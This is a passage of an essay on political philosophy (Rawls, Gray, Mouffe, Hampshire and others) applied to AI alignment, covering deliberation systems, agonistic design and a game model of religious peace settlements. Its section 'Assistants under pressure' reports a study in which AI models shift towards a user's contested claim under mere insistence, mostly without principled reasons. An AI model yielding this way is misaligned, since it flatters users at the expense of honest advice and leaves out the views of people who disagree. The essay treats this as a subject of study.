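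Gray thinks people should seek terms of peace because value pluralism is true. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, say that they "choose to treat" disagreements as basic and "proceed as if" these will last. In the 2024 paper they follow Rorty in saying that a theory can only be judged by its usefulness. Someone who believes in a single true morality could adopt their assumption for practical purposes, just as an engineer may treat the ground as flat. They therefore avoid the objection that Gray rests peace on a philosophy many of the parties reject, and they are closer to Horton on this point.

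But they do not always keep to the "as if" assumption. They also describe morality and social order as contingent human constructions that reflect no deeper reality, and they cite J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* when they suggest that a single true vision may be a philosophical artifact. A Catholic could accept the working assumption but not this stronger claim. Berlin could not accept the stronger claim either, because he thought that some goods have authority over everyone. The argument for managing conflict does not need that claim, and more people could accept the argument without it.

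Leibo and colleagues' minimum terms also owe more to Rorty than to Gray, who does not regard the universal evils as conventional. They describe the condemnation of war crimes as a socially constructed principle, which people defend on pragmatic grounds within systems such as liberal democracy. Their reasoning about one example in the 2024 paper is very close to Rorty's ethnocentrism. They imagine a law that would make every AI system reprimand people for impolite speech, and call this "relatively dystopian" for the liberal democracies they live in. They explain that their own society's norms are strong on the issue, and add that other societies might see it less negatively.

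Federal enforcement of school desegregation, which they cite to show that coercion can make people comply, fits neither Gray nor Rorty very well. The federal government upset a settled local order that many white Southerners wanted to keep, and it did so in the name of equal citizenship. Rawls can explain why this was right, since nobody could expect Black citizens, as free and equal people, to accept segregation. A theory that aims at low conflict has a harder time explaining it, at least in the short run, because enforcement brought crowds and soldiers to the school gates.

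### Flourishing, legitimacy and wider constraints

The authors say they want more than peace. The 2024 paper describes collective flourishing as a state of effective cooperation and adaptation with "continuous innovation and growth". This ideal is fairly specific, and villagers who want to farm as their grandparents did may have no use for continuous growth. It probably belongs to the thick morality of places like those where the authors work, by their own account of thick and thin morality.

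They also suggest that flourishing might come about if small groups, protected from predation by others, tried out different norms, and successful norms spread as others chose to copy them. This seems closer to the tradition Gray rejects, in which people experiment freely and gradually find better ways to live, than to Gray's own view. It differs from that tradition because the authors do not expect the experiments to end in agreement. Following a hypothesis of Walzer's, they suggest making it easy to start or join churches, companies and movements, since people who belong to several groups may find it easier to understand their opponents. This policy would disadvantage a sect that wants its children to belong to no other group.

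The authors mostly treat flourishing as something that peace makes possible, though, because people who spend less time and money on conflict have more for other things. They do not say what to do when promoting flourishing would threaten peace, for instance when a reform would help many people but start a bitter dispute. Until they do, it is hard to count flourishing as a second standard alongside peace.

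Leibo and colleagues call what powerful actors do legitimate when weaker actors see it as appropriate. Since "appropriate" describes what a community approves of, legitimacy in this sense is a fact about opinion. If a population has learned to approve of a harsh ruler, the ruler is legitimate. This view is much closer to Cockram's reading of Gray than to Rawls, who thinks that the use of power needs a justification its subjects could reasonably accept.

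They do care about people who lose. They say that every decision about a shared AI system pleases some groups more than others, and that a society does well only if it also keeps "the losers engaged". They want developers to disclose any norms they deliberately built in. They suspect that the legitimacy of a procedure matters more to stability than how well an AI system combines everyone's preferences. They compare the people who rate a model's answers to a jury, which applies rules it did not write and may not like.

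The conflict-management view inherits its emphasis on procedure from Hampshire. But Hampshire thinks a procedure that ignores one side is unjust anywhere, whereas in Leibo and colleagues' litigant example, it is enough that the loser regards the process as valid. If a village council never lets women speak and the women have come to accept this, Hampshire can call its decisions unjust, but Leibo and colleagues can do so only by appealing to the norms of some wider community.

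That wider community comes in through their requirement that groups customise AI systems "while respecting broader societal constraints". They never say what the constraints are, and the 2024 paper describes the base provider's guardrails only as "fundamental safety, ethical, and legal safeguards". Unlike Rawls's constraints, which come from his theory of justice, these come from whichever society surrounds the community. In a liberal democracy they would presumably include equal rights, and the result might resemble Rawls's society with more local variety. In a theocracy the same requirement could protect a ban on blasphemy.

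The conflict-management view is therefore best described as a modus vivendi with a pragmatist justification and some of Hampshire's trust in procedure. Its liberal features depend mostly on where its users live. Rorty would accept that dependence, but he would still openly try to win people over to liberalism.

### Is Mouffe a theorist of stability?

Leibo and colleagues say their view resembles Mouffe's and that of the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, because both "emphasize society's stability in the face of irreducible internal disagreement". They cite her in the same way several times in the 2024 paper. The forum version omits both the comparison and her name, so the argument evidently doesn't depend on her work.

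The comparison has some merit. Mouffe opens the 1999 essay by warning about growing disaffection with democratic institutions and the success of the extreme right, and she fears for the future of democracy if theorists cannot explain these developments. She says politics consists in "domesticating hostility", and in *Agonistics* she asks for institutions that let conflict take an agonistic form. Someone reading only these passages could reasonably take her for a theorist of peaceful coexistence.

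*Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project* (Jones, 2014) reports that Mouffe thinks the central weakness of Rawls and Habermas is their refusal to acknowledge conflict and pluralism at the deepest level. Leibo and colleagues make a similar complaint about alignment researchers, and their view of legitimacy is also close to hers. Mouffe argues that any power able to impose itself must have been recognized as legitimate by some people, and that if legitimacy has no basis prior to politics, it rests on some successful form of power.

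But she draws a different conclusion from this. She says her project is distinctive because it acknowledges relations of power "and the need to transform them". To show how people can lose their voice without any open conflict, she borrows an example that the philosopher Stanley Cavell used against Rawls. Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, cannot show which rule her husband has broken, because the moral consensus around her marriage leaves her without words for what is wrong. An AI system that learned the household's norms from approval and disapproval would have detected no problem until Nora left.

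The quilt metaphor is a problem for the comparison with Mouffe. Leibo and colleagues treat procedures and institutions as stitching that can be sound whatever the patterns on the patches. Mouffe rejects this separation, concluding from Wittgenstein that "procedures always involve substantial ethical commitments". Hampshire is a much better source for the metaphor because he separates justice in procedure from justice in substance.

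The authors cite Habermas when they set aside the disputes that better information might resolve. Mouffe reports that he makes a similar division, leaving questions about the good life and bargains between interest groups outside rational debate. On this point the authors are closer to Habermas, Mouffe's main opponent, than to Mouffe.

One of the authors' ideas could bring them closer to Mouffe. In a forum reply, they explain that in their theory personal values result from conventions, norms and institutions. Mouffe similarly argues that power shapes political identities. If institutions shape what people want, then someone who manages conflict between existing wants is also, to some extent, preserving the institutions that produced them. Mouffe makes this a central concern of democratic politics, whereas the authors use the idea that institutions shape values mainly to argue against treating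 values as fixed.

Leibo and colleagues inherit part of Mouffe's criticism of consensus and little of her programme. In her later conversation with Ouziel, Mouffe contrasts her own view with an "associative" one, in which politics is the field of joint action and consensus. Leibo and colleagues reject consensus on values, but they emphasise coordination and cooperation, which makes their view partly associative.

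### One assistant for a divided region

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a company provides one AI assistant to all the public schools in a region where same-sex marriage is legal. One religious community wants the assistant to teach that marriage joins a man and a woman. Another wants it to say nothing about the subject and send pupils to their parents. Secular citizens want it to talk about same-sex couples the way it talks about other couples. A twelve-year-old asks the assistant whether two women can marry in the region, and then whether it is wrong for them to marry.

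None of the theorists gives a reason to mislead her about the law. The community that prefers silence might object even to a plain "yes", but everyone can check the answer. The second question is harder. None of the theorists wrote about such a machine, so we have to infer their advice from their principles.

Rawls would treat the assistant as part of a public institution. It should explain that the law gives same-sex couples the same rights as other citizens, give the public reasons for this, and add that religions differ over what marriage means, without saying whether any religion is right. Both communities could complain that the public reasons already favour the law they oppose. Some secular parents would complain too, because they want the school to say there is nothing wrong with these marriages, and Rawls would let the school defend only their legal equality.

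Berlin would probably want the assistant to help the girl understand what each side cares about and what she would give up by following either. He has no formula for settling the question. His approach seems generous, but a believer who thinks God has settled the matter would object to calling it a conflict between genuine goods.

Rorty would want a good answer to include a story about two women raising a child, told so that the girl could imagine being that child. If her family had taught her otherwise, he would openly hope to change her mind. Both religious communities would object strongly, and they would be right about what he was trying to do.

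Mouffe would distrust an assistant that made the dispute seem settled or merely private. An assistant based on her theory might describe how campaigners got the law changed, who opposed the change and why, and how people on either side can still organise. It would present the religious communities as adversaries with every right to argue, as long as they accept liberty and equality for all. Anyone who rejected those principles would, in the terms she uses in Electra, remain an enemy and have no part in the agonistic struggle. Parents who want a calm classroom would object to this assistant, as would believers who dislike hearing their doctrine presented as one side's political programme.

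Hampshire would care less about the answer than about how the company reached it. He would want the company to hear both communities and the secular citizens before writing any rule, and his principle gives no reason to leave out pupils with two mothers. The losing side should then accept the rule and try to change it later. A community that considers marriage a matter of revelation may reply that a hearing is the wrong way to decide it.

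Gray would look for a bargain, perhaps one that differed from district to district. In one district the assistant might set out the range of views, and in another it might state the law and refer the moral question to the family. He would rule out humiliation, so no district could have the assistant tell a pupil that her mothers are depraved. Secular citizens would object that a child's education should not depend on where she lives. A gay pupil in a conservative district would have the strongest reason to object but would take no part in the negotiations.

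The nearest case in the 2025 paper is a baker who refuses on religious grounds to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Leibo and colleagues say that a robust society must often manage such claims "rather than simply rejecting them". But it is usually easier for a couple to find another baker than for a pupil to change schools. Leibo and colleagues might also reject the set-up, because they prefer many specialised assistants to a single one, but separate assistants would not remove the problem. They say that once a personalised system deals with other people, the norms of the group govern what it may say. A class is a group, so somebody still has to decide whether the relevant norms are those of the class, the family, the religious community or the region.

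If the company had to supply one assistant, the framework would keep the assistant's basic safeguards and let schools or the regional authority decide how it discusses marriage. The authors doubt that enforced neutrality reduces polarisation, and they think no answer can be neutral between all groups, even on questions of fact. They suggest a compromise that a finite number of groups can accept. In this region, that probably means an assistant that states the law, says that people disagree about the rest, and suggests talking to an adult.

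Gray's bargain would produce roughly the same result, and the same pupils would object. A girl with two mothers would learn from her school that her family is controversial. Gray could ask whether the answer humiliates her, though people would dispute what counts as humiliation. Leibo and colleagues would have to rely on the wider society's constraints to set such a limit. Those constraints help her while the law recognises her mothers' marriage, but they might change if voters repealed that law.

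## What happens when AI systems are built to find agreement or to show disagreement?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought Rawls's later work into the debate about AI alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways of finding them.

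The first is an overlapping consensus on human rights. Someone who believes that life is sacred and someone who sees rights as a contract between citizen and state can both oppose torture. Gabriel also points to African, Islamic, Western and Confucian justifications for human rights. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they give little help in choosing between two permissible answers. Rights to food or health care would give an AI system more guidance, but they have less support.

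Gabriel also considers published codes of AI ethics. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of them and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, had little part in the debate. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". On Mouffe's account, people who all endorse fairness can still be adversaries over what it requires.

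The second way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Gabriel suggests they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might want the worst off to benefit most from it.

The third is social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Gabriel therefore also discusses voting and public debate on the principles themselves.

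Gabriel has continued to stress fair processes. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025), which presents an account he developed with Geoff Keeling, treats the principles such processes produce as the proper target for alignment. Bashir's interview with him for The Gradient, a podcast about AI, included discussion of agonism and Rawls's problem of stability.

### Choosing principles behind a veil

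In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, based an experiment on the veil of ignorance. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose between two principles for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. One was to help wherever this would raise the group's total most, and the other was to help the worst-off member. Some participants knew whether they were well or badly placed in the group, and others did not. The choice affected participants' earnings.

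People who did not know their position more often chose to help the worst off, and more of them explained their choice in terms of fairness. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the difference. The participants then learned their positions and could choose again. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have paid them more.

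This second round resembles Rawls's test of whether people keep terms after gaining the upper hand, though it came soon after the first and only small sums were at stake. The experiment also hid less from participants than Rawls's veil does. They did not know how well placed they were, but they still knew their religion and moral beliefs. The results are therefore evidence about conflicts of interest, such as who should get help first, but we can learn little from them about a conflict between believers and atheists over what a school should teach.

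### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published trials of a system that works on contested opinions, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.

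The system then holds a simulated election, using a voting rule called the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. The method compares the drafts in pairs and can pick a winner even when majority preferences are circular. Participants rank the leading drafts, criticise the winner in writing, and receive revised versions to rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

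*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that over 5,700 people took part and that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would mean no preference, but the system took seconds rather than the minutes a person needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that.

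That last result bears on Wiredu's complaint that a permanent minority may have seats but no influence. Minorities did influence the text here, though it was not going to become law. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They also note that the system assumes sincerity, and that regular users might learn to misstate their views to shift the statement in their favor.

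The agreement the Habermas Machine produces also differs in kind from Rawls's overlapping consensus. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. Rawls asks for moral support that would survive a shift in power. A participant might endorse a statement on the voting age because it is well written or vague, or because she wants to finish. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives from principled support in one session, and would have to return to the same people after an election had changed who held power.

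### Is agreement the right thing to optimise?

According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats a certain consensus as a precondition of the kind of discussion he has in mind, not as a result that deliberation should be arranged to produce.

The criticism is partly right. Habermas does hold that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in rational discussion, but he means agreement that people reach by giving each other reasons. In the 2024 trials, the participants never spoke to one another. Each wrote to the machine and read a statement selected because a model predicted that the group would like it. They may have thought carefully about that statement, and many reported learning about other views, but this is not the same as arguing with someone who can reply.

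Selecting for approval could cause more trouble in larger groups, where Tessler and colleagues warn that the safest statement may be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But a minority with one member at each table could be left out of all 100 statements, and the later stages would then have no record of its view.

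Tessler and colleagues also widen the goal to include group statements that record disagreement as well as agreement, citing Mouffe's 1999 essay on the value of recognising legitimate differences. A group might agree, for instance, that schools should teach more about politics, and record that it is split on votes for 16-year-olds. Parliament would still have to decide the voting age. Tessler and colleagues hope that the losing side will then accept the outcome because the process was fair, which puts them closer to Hampshire than to Mouffe. Mouffe would ask who chose the question and whether the losing side could change the rules.

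Zaghouani would require every draft to include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts that remain. His system would choose the statement $s$ that maximises

$$\alpha\,\text{Endorse}(s) + \beta\,\text{Cov}(s) + \gamma\,\text{Div}(s) - \delta\,\text{Era}(s)$$

where the terms stand for predicted approval, coverage of the main groups of opinion, coverage of minority opinions, and the omission of important criticisms. A statement that everyone liked because it left out an awkward objection would lose points under the last term. Participants could also challenge a clause that misrepresented them. This is a sensible design, but nobody has tested it yet. The four weights settle how much agreement is worth compared with dissent, and Zaghouani wants participants' representatives to help fix their limits before discussion begins. Those representatives would have to reach an agreement of their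 own first.

### An image generator on agonist lines

Other researchers have built systems meant to show disagreement. In early 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it added racial diversity to historical images, including those of Nazi soldiers, and many objected. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, take this as evidence that developers should not quietly impose one standard of representation, and they draw on Mouffe to design an alternative.

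Their system searches Wikipedia for pages related to the user's request and ranks them by controversy, measured as edits per editor. A page with 2,000 edits by 100 people scores ten times as high as one with 2,000 by 1,000 people. A language model uses the highest-ranked pages to write interpretations of the request that challenge what an average person would picture, and gives a reason for each. The user has to open an interpretation and wait three seconds before accepting it and generating images.

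The study compared this with three other interfaces. Twenty-nine people recruited from a university each spent about an hour making a collage of ten images on a subject such as "a gun owner" or "World War II". They started with the basic interface and then improved the collage with the other three in varying order, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers coded whether the participant had already intended to make each added image.

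| Interface | What it did with the request | Images the participant already had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Generated images directly | 98% |
| Diverse | Rewrote the request to add demographic diversity | 95% |
| Reformulating | Suggested more detailed and attractive versions | 90% |
| Agonistic | Offered contested interpretations with reasons | 67% |

Participants also reported rethinking their subject most after using the agonistic interface. One who asked for an image of the signing of the Declaration of Independence saw Haiti's declaration and realised she had been thinking only of the American one. People mentioned diversity as a reason for adding an image more often with this interface than with the one that simply inserted diversity, which suggests that they mind diversity less when the interface gives them a reason for it.

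Participants added only about three images each with the agonistic interface, so a third of them is about one image per person. Shaw and colleagues had also instructed the language model to challenge people's assumptions, so it is unsurprising that this design produced more rethinking than the others.

The study measured reflection, meaning whether people questioned their own picture of something, much as Rorty's ironist questions her own vocabulary. Mouffe's adversaries want to win, and they face opponents who want to stop them. The participants had no opponents and could leave out anything they disliked. One recognised that Sudanese Arabs were missing from her collage of "an Arab person" but then rejected the image because it did not resonate with her, and no Sudanese Arab was there to object. The system also relies on Wikipedia, so it can find a dispute only after persistent editors have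 taken it up.

### Negotiating over Montreal's streets

Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025), in *Negotiative Alignment*, began with people who already disagreed. They worked with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQIA2+ people and immigrants, and interviewed 28 of them about public space. Twelve rated pictures of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, inclusivity, appearance and practicality, first alone and then in small groups. Seventeen ranked seven pictures on each of 12 criteria.

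On one street, some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave accessibility a 4 and wheelchair users gave it a 1. The average, 2.5, matches neither group's experience. Discussion resolved some disagreements, such as whether a ramp was there, but not others. Older participants tended to find lively streets noisy and crowded, while LGBTQIA2+ participants often valued the same liveliness. Rankings revealed conflicts that ratings had hidden, because people had to put one street above another. The results for each group often rest on only two people, so they illustrate such conflicts but don't show how common they are in Montreal.

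Mushkani and colleagues then propose that an AI system should change the weight of each group's ratings as disagreements appear. They ran a small prototype on the inclusivity ratings for one street. Six groups had rated the street 3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7, an average of 2.07. The program gave more weight to groups whose ratings were further from the current result. This raised the weight of the group that had given 3.0 from about 17 to 32 per cent, and the overall score to about 2.2. Participants had given the street 2.6 when they discussed it in person.

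The prototype still produces a single average, only with different weights, so its result does not preserve disagreement. It also gives views more weight the further they are from the average, whatever the reason. A group that disliked a street because it welcomed gay people could gain influence in the same way as a wheelchair user who could not get onto the pavement. Anyone who knew the rule would also have reason to exaggerate their views.

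The full proposal would use formal bargaining rules, such as the one devised by the mathematician John Nash. His rule picks the outcome that maximises the product of what each party gains over having no deal. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and without a deal the first would get 40 and the second nothing. If $x$ is the first party's share, the rule maximises $(x-40)(100-x)$, which gives $x = 70$. The party that would do better without a deal gets more. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that such rules assume the parties bargain from equal positions, and call for versions that protect disadvantaged groups. Gray's modus vivendi has the same problem whenever the parties' positions are unequal.

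### Assistants under pressure

An assistant can also hide disagreement by giving in to its user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* tests this with two-turn conversations. The user makes a contested claim and asks for advice, then insists on the claim without giving a new reason. In one example, a user plans to put all their emergency savings into one cryptocurrency, hears why this is risky, and replies that the assistant is being too cautious.

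Three outside annotators judged whether the second answer marked the limits of the view it expressed, named the competing view, and based any change of position on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81 per cent of 100. The annotators coded 18 per cent of Claude's changes of position as principled, and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's. The paper presents the study as an illustration, and both developers have since released newer models.

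The paper's combined score needs more caution. It multiplies the three judgements, each between 0 and 1, so its average cannot be higher than the share of second answers in which the model marked the limits of its view. For Claude that share was 11.6 per cent, but the reported average is 0.21. Both figures can be correct only if the average leaves out some conversations. The simpler finding, that both models often gave way to insistence alone, does not depend on the score.

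Both models scored lowest on personal and professional questions, where the claims concern values and there are fewer facts to check. On the conflict-management view, these are the questions where an assistant most needs to include other people's positions. Training makes this harder, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. The appropriateness framework's principle of continual adaptation could have the same effect. If a system keeps learning from approval and disapproval, and only its own users give that feedback, it may learn to leave out their opponents' views.

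The paper also acknowledges that somebody has to decide what counts as a principled reason. An annotator trained at a university may accept a study as a principled reason for changing one's mind but reject the teaching of elders.

### Developers' published rules

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle contested questions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep divisions. Its default is for Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself, without pretending that clear facts are in doubt. Rawls asks for similar restraint from judges and officials, but he also expects them to make decisions and defend them with public reasons.

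When ethical traditions conflict, the same document favours the strands that emphasise cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. This is close to Gray's modus vivendi, except that Gray does not require the parties to think the terms are fair.

In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI also asks the assistant to take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions fairly, but to say plainly when something is clearly wrong, such as genocide or slavery. This combination is closest to Berlin's view. He wanted people to understand values they did not share, but still thought some acts were inhuman whatever the law said.

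Neither company's rules are agonistic, but Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. A tenant who wants rent control could use Claude to prepare for a council meeting, and her landlord could use it to prepare a reply, but they would still have to argue their cases at the meeting, and one of them might lose.

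## Does a peace that rests on interests survive a shift in power?

Leibo and colleagues, like Gray, do not mind if people keep the terms of a peace out of self-interest. Rawls objected that such a peace lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Game theory can make this objection precise by specifying how far power must shift before one side has reason to attack.

### A treaty as a repeated game

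Suppose two sides meet every year, and each either keeps the peace or attacks. A year of peace is worth $R$ to each side. A side that attacks while the other keeps the peace gets $T$ that year, which is more than $R$. After that, neither side trusts the other, and each gets only $P$ a year from open conflict. A side multiplies next year's payoff by a weight $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the following year's by $\delta^2$, and so on. A patient side has a high $\delta$.

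Keeping the peace for good is worth $R/(1-\delta)$, and attacking now is worth $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Peace is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

| The side deciding | T | R | P | Lowest weight that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stronger, moved by interest alone | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Stronger, with a moral cost of 1 for breaking faith | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

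A side with a weight of 0.7 keeps the peace in the first case and breaks it in the second. Its aims and patience are the same in both, but in the second it is strong enough to expect a tolerable result from conflict. This is a numerical example of Rawls's objection. In the third case the same side dislikes breaking its word, and that is enough to keep the peace.

But the scruple achieves less than Rawls wanted. It raises the value of $P$ above which a side with a weight of 0.7 attacks from about 2.14 to about 2.57. If $P$ rises above 3, conflict has a higher payoff than peace, and neither side will hold back, however patient it is. Rawls's religious citizen is different because she sees no gain in forced worship. For her, $T$ is no higher than $R$, so it does not matter how strong her church becomes. Moral commitment protects a peace against every shift in power only if it changes what people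 want in this way, or outweighs anything they could gain by winning.

The model leaves out a good deal. It has two sides that each act as one person, and no ruler who could punish an attack. Both sides know the payoffs, whereas real people may go to war over a mistaken belief. Conflict lasts forever, so the stronger side can't hope to win once and for all. The payoffs also stay fixed, so the model can't explain why a side that is growing weaker might, out of fear, want to fight while it still can.

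### Three religious settlements

Rawls's example of a fragile truce was the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Three settlements between such parties in early modern Europe provide a rough test of his claim.

In 1555 the princes of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states, made peace at Augsburg. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disliked his choice could leave. The peace left out Calvinists. It also required a bishop who ruled a territory to give it up if he became Protestant, a clause that Protestants never accepted.

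These terms held, with strains, for 63 years. In that time several princes converted to Calvinism, while the Catholic Church recovered much of its confidence and some of its lost territory. Each side formed an armed alliance, and war began in 1618. In 1629, after a run of victories, the Catholic emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. He claimed that he was only enforcing the Augsburg terms as Catholics understood them.

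Rawls would have expected the stronger side to do something like this. Yet Ferdinand's order was bad policy, because it alienated Protestant princes who had stayed loyal to him. It was in his interest to leave the terms alone, but he seems to have issued the order largely from religious conviction. As Rawls knew, principles protect a peace only if they are of the right kind.

The French settlement had a king to enforce it. Henri IV, a Protestant leader who had converted to Catholicism, ended nearly four decades of civil wars with the Edict of Nantes in 1598. It let the Huguenots (French Protestants) worship in most places where they were already established and keep armed garrisons at the Crown's expense. Dees (1999), in *Establishing Toleration*, argues that neither side trusted the other, but both more or less trusted Henri to punish whoever broke the peace first. As long as they trusted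 him to do so, each side's best response to the other was to keep a wary truce.

A Catholic fanatic killed Henri in 1610. According to Dees, the Huguenots believed by 1615 that the new government would let Catholics attack them without punishment. If the Catholics stood to gain by fighting whatever the Huguenots did, the Huguenots were better off striking first. Many joined a revolt by discontented nobles, and after Louis XIII marched an army into the largely Protestant territory of Béarn in 1620, they launched a full-scale rebellion. They were defeated and lost their garrisons. Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685.

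The first shift in power here was in who controlled the enforcer, and the side that felt weaker acted first. The Huguenots' fear may have been mistaken, but Dees says this is hard to judge because their distrust also made Catholics distrust them. Rawls's test better fits what happened at the end, when the Crown no longer needed to fear the Huguenots and withdrew their rights.

The French case also counts against the hopeful part of Rawls's theory, in which a reluctant truce gradually turns into agreement on principle. Dees finds no such change in the twenty years after the edict. He argues that Catholics and Huguenots both preferred the truce to a deeper peace in which each accepted toleration as good in itself, because that would have meant giving up the goal of a France united in the true faith, which both considered a religious duty. They were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, where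 both sides would prefer the deeper peace and lack only the assurance that the other would keep it, an assurance that better institutions might supply. Dees concludes that only something like a conversion could have changed their minds, and that argument alone could not have produced one.

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in the Empire in 1648, is the hardest of the three for Rawls to explain. The treaty included the Calvinists and, in most of the Empire, fixed public worship as it had been in 1624, so a ruler who changed his faith could no longer change his subjects' faith. When the imperial assembly dealt with religion, Catholics and Protestants met separately and had to agree, so the Catholic majority could not outvote the Protestants. France and Sweden guaranteed the treaty.

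Power then shifted several times. Sweden declined and Prussia rose. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony, where the Reformation had begun, became a Catholic to win the Polish crown, but Saxony stayed Lutheran. In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate took a large church from his Calvinist subjects and gave it back after Protestant princes retaliated against Catholics in their own lands. Some breaches went unrepaired, such as the archbishop of Salzburg's expulsion of about 20,000 Protestants in the early 1730s. But the Empire had no further general war of religion before it ended in 1806.

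The parties made this peace out of interest. The pope condemned it, and its text still expressed the hope that the churches would one day agree. By the late eighteenth century many Germans did favour toleration on principle, so Rawls could say that the truce had become something better by then. But the terms had already survived large changes in power, mainly because they limited what a prince could gain by growing stronger. He could not easily use his strength to win converts, and he knew that others would punish him for trying.

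The three cases, all from one period, support only a narrower claim than Rawls's. A peace that rests on interests is fragile when its terms are disputed or when one person enforces them, but careful terms and several enforcers can make it last for generations.

### What defenders of modus vivendi can answer

One reply is that habit and trust grow under a peace, whatever its origins. England's Toleration Act of 1689 seems to support this. It covered only Protestants who accepted the Trinity, but Parliament never revoked it and had extended full rights to Catholics by 1829. Even in France, Dees notes, where Catholics and Huguenots were roughly equal in number, they sometimes shared public offices and cemeteries, and their children often married each other.

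He attributes England's success mostly to luck. Most monarchs supported toleration, there were so many sects that nearly everyone needed it, and Protestants of all kinds feared Catholic France. Elections, markets and individual freedom of worship helped only once enough people were already tolerant. In the American South, for example, restaurant owners who served Black customers in a free market lost business because white customers left. Trust can therefore grow under a truce, but not reliably.

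Defenders of a peace that rests on interests can also point out that shared principles fail. Rawls himself compared tolerance and fairness to capital that loses its value unless people keep renewing it. In Germany, the three parties most committed to the Weimar Republic won about three quarters of the vote in January 1919 and lost their majority in June 1920. Much of the German elite never accepted the republic's principles, so a Rawlsian can reply that the consensus was never genuine. But if Rawlsians say this about every consensus that collapses, we can't use history to test their claim that genuine ones last.

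Real settlements also rarely rest on interest alone. In *Is Modus Vivendi the best realistic alternative to Public Justification Liberalism?*, Zuolo quotes Horton's observation that people typically share some moral commitments, which are often quite extensive but vague. Horton also connects such a settlement to political legitimacy in *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi* (2018). In the game, these shared commitments act like the moral penalty for breaking faith. They make peace sturdier without the full agreement on justice that Rawls wanted, but vague commitments may fail just when a party has most to gain from breaking the peace.

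The most relevant reply is that the parties can change the terms when power shifts. Zuolo cites Rossi's description of a modus vivendi as a framework that the parties could have designed and adjusted through continual bargaining. Zanetti (2011) similarly contrasts peace, which is negotiable, with Rawls's justice, which is not.

In the game, for example, the stronger side, with a weight of 0.7, attacks when peace is worth 3 to it but not when peace is worth 3.25. If the weaker side gives up the extra 0.25, peace is worth 2.75 to it. If it also expects only 0.5 from conflict, it needs a weight of just 0.5 to keep the new terms. Both sides are then better off than they would be at war, though the weaker side gets less from peace than it did before.

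Rawls thought that leaving basic rights open to bargaining makes politics more dangerous, because each group keeps hoping to reopen the question from a stronger position. A group in steady decline also worries that a concession this year may be followed by another demand next year, so it may prefer to fight at once, as the Huguenots did. Bargaining therefore works better with one modest shift in power than with a decline with no visible end. The negotiators at Westphalia seem to have understood this, because they put the religious map largely beyond bargaining.

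Many shifts in power are temporary, however. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has argued that parties that lose elections accept the result because they expect a fair chance of winning later. Interest can sustain a peace through any number of such shifts. The objection is strongest when one side gains an advantage that it expects to keep.

### Could one patch outgrow the quilt?

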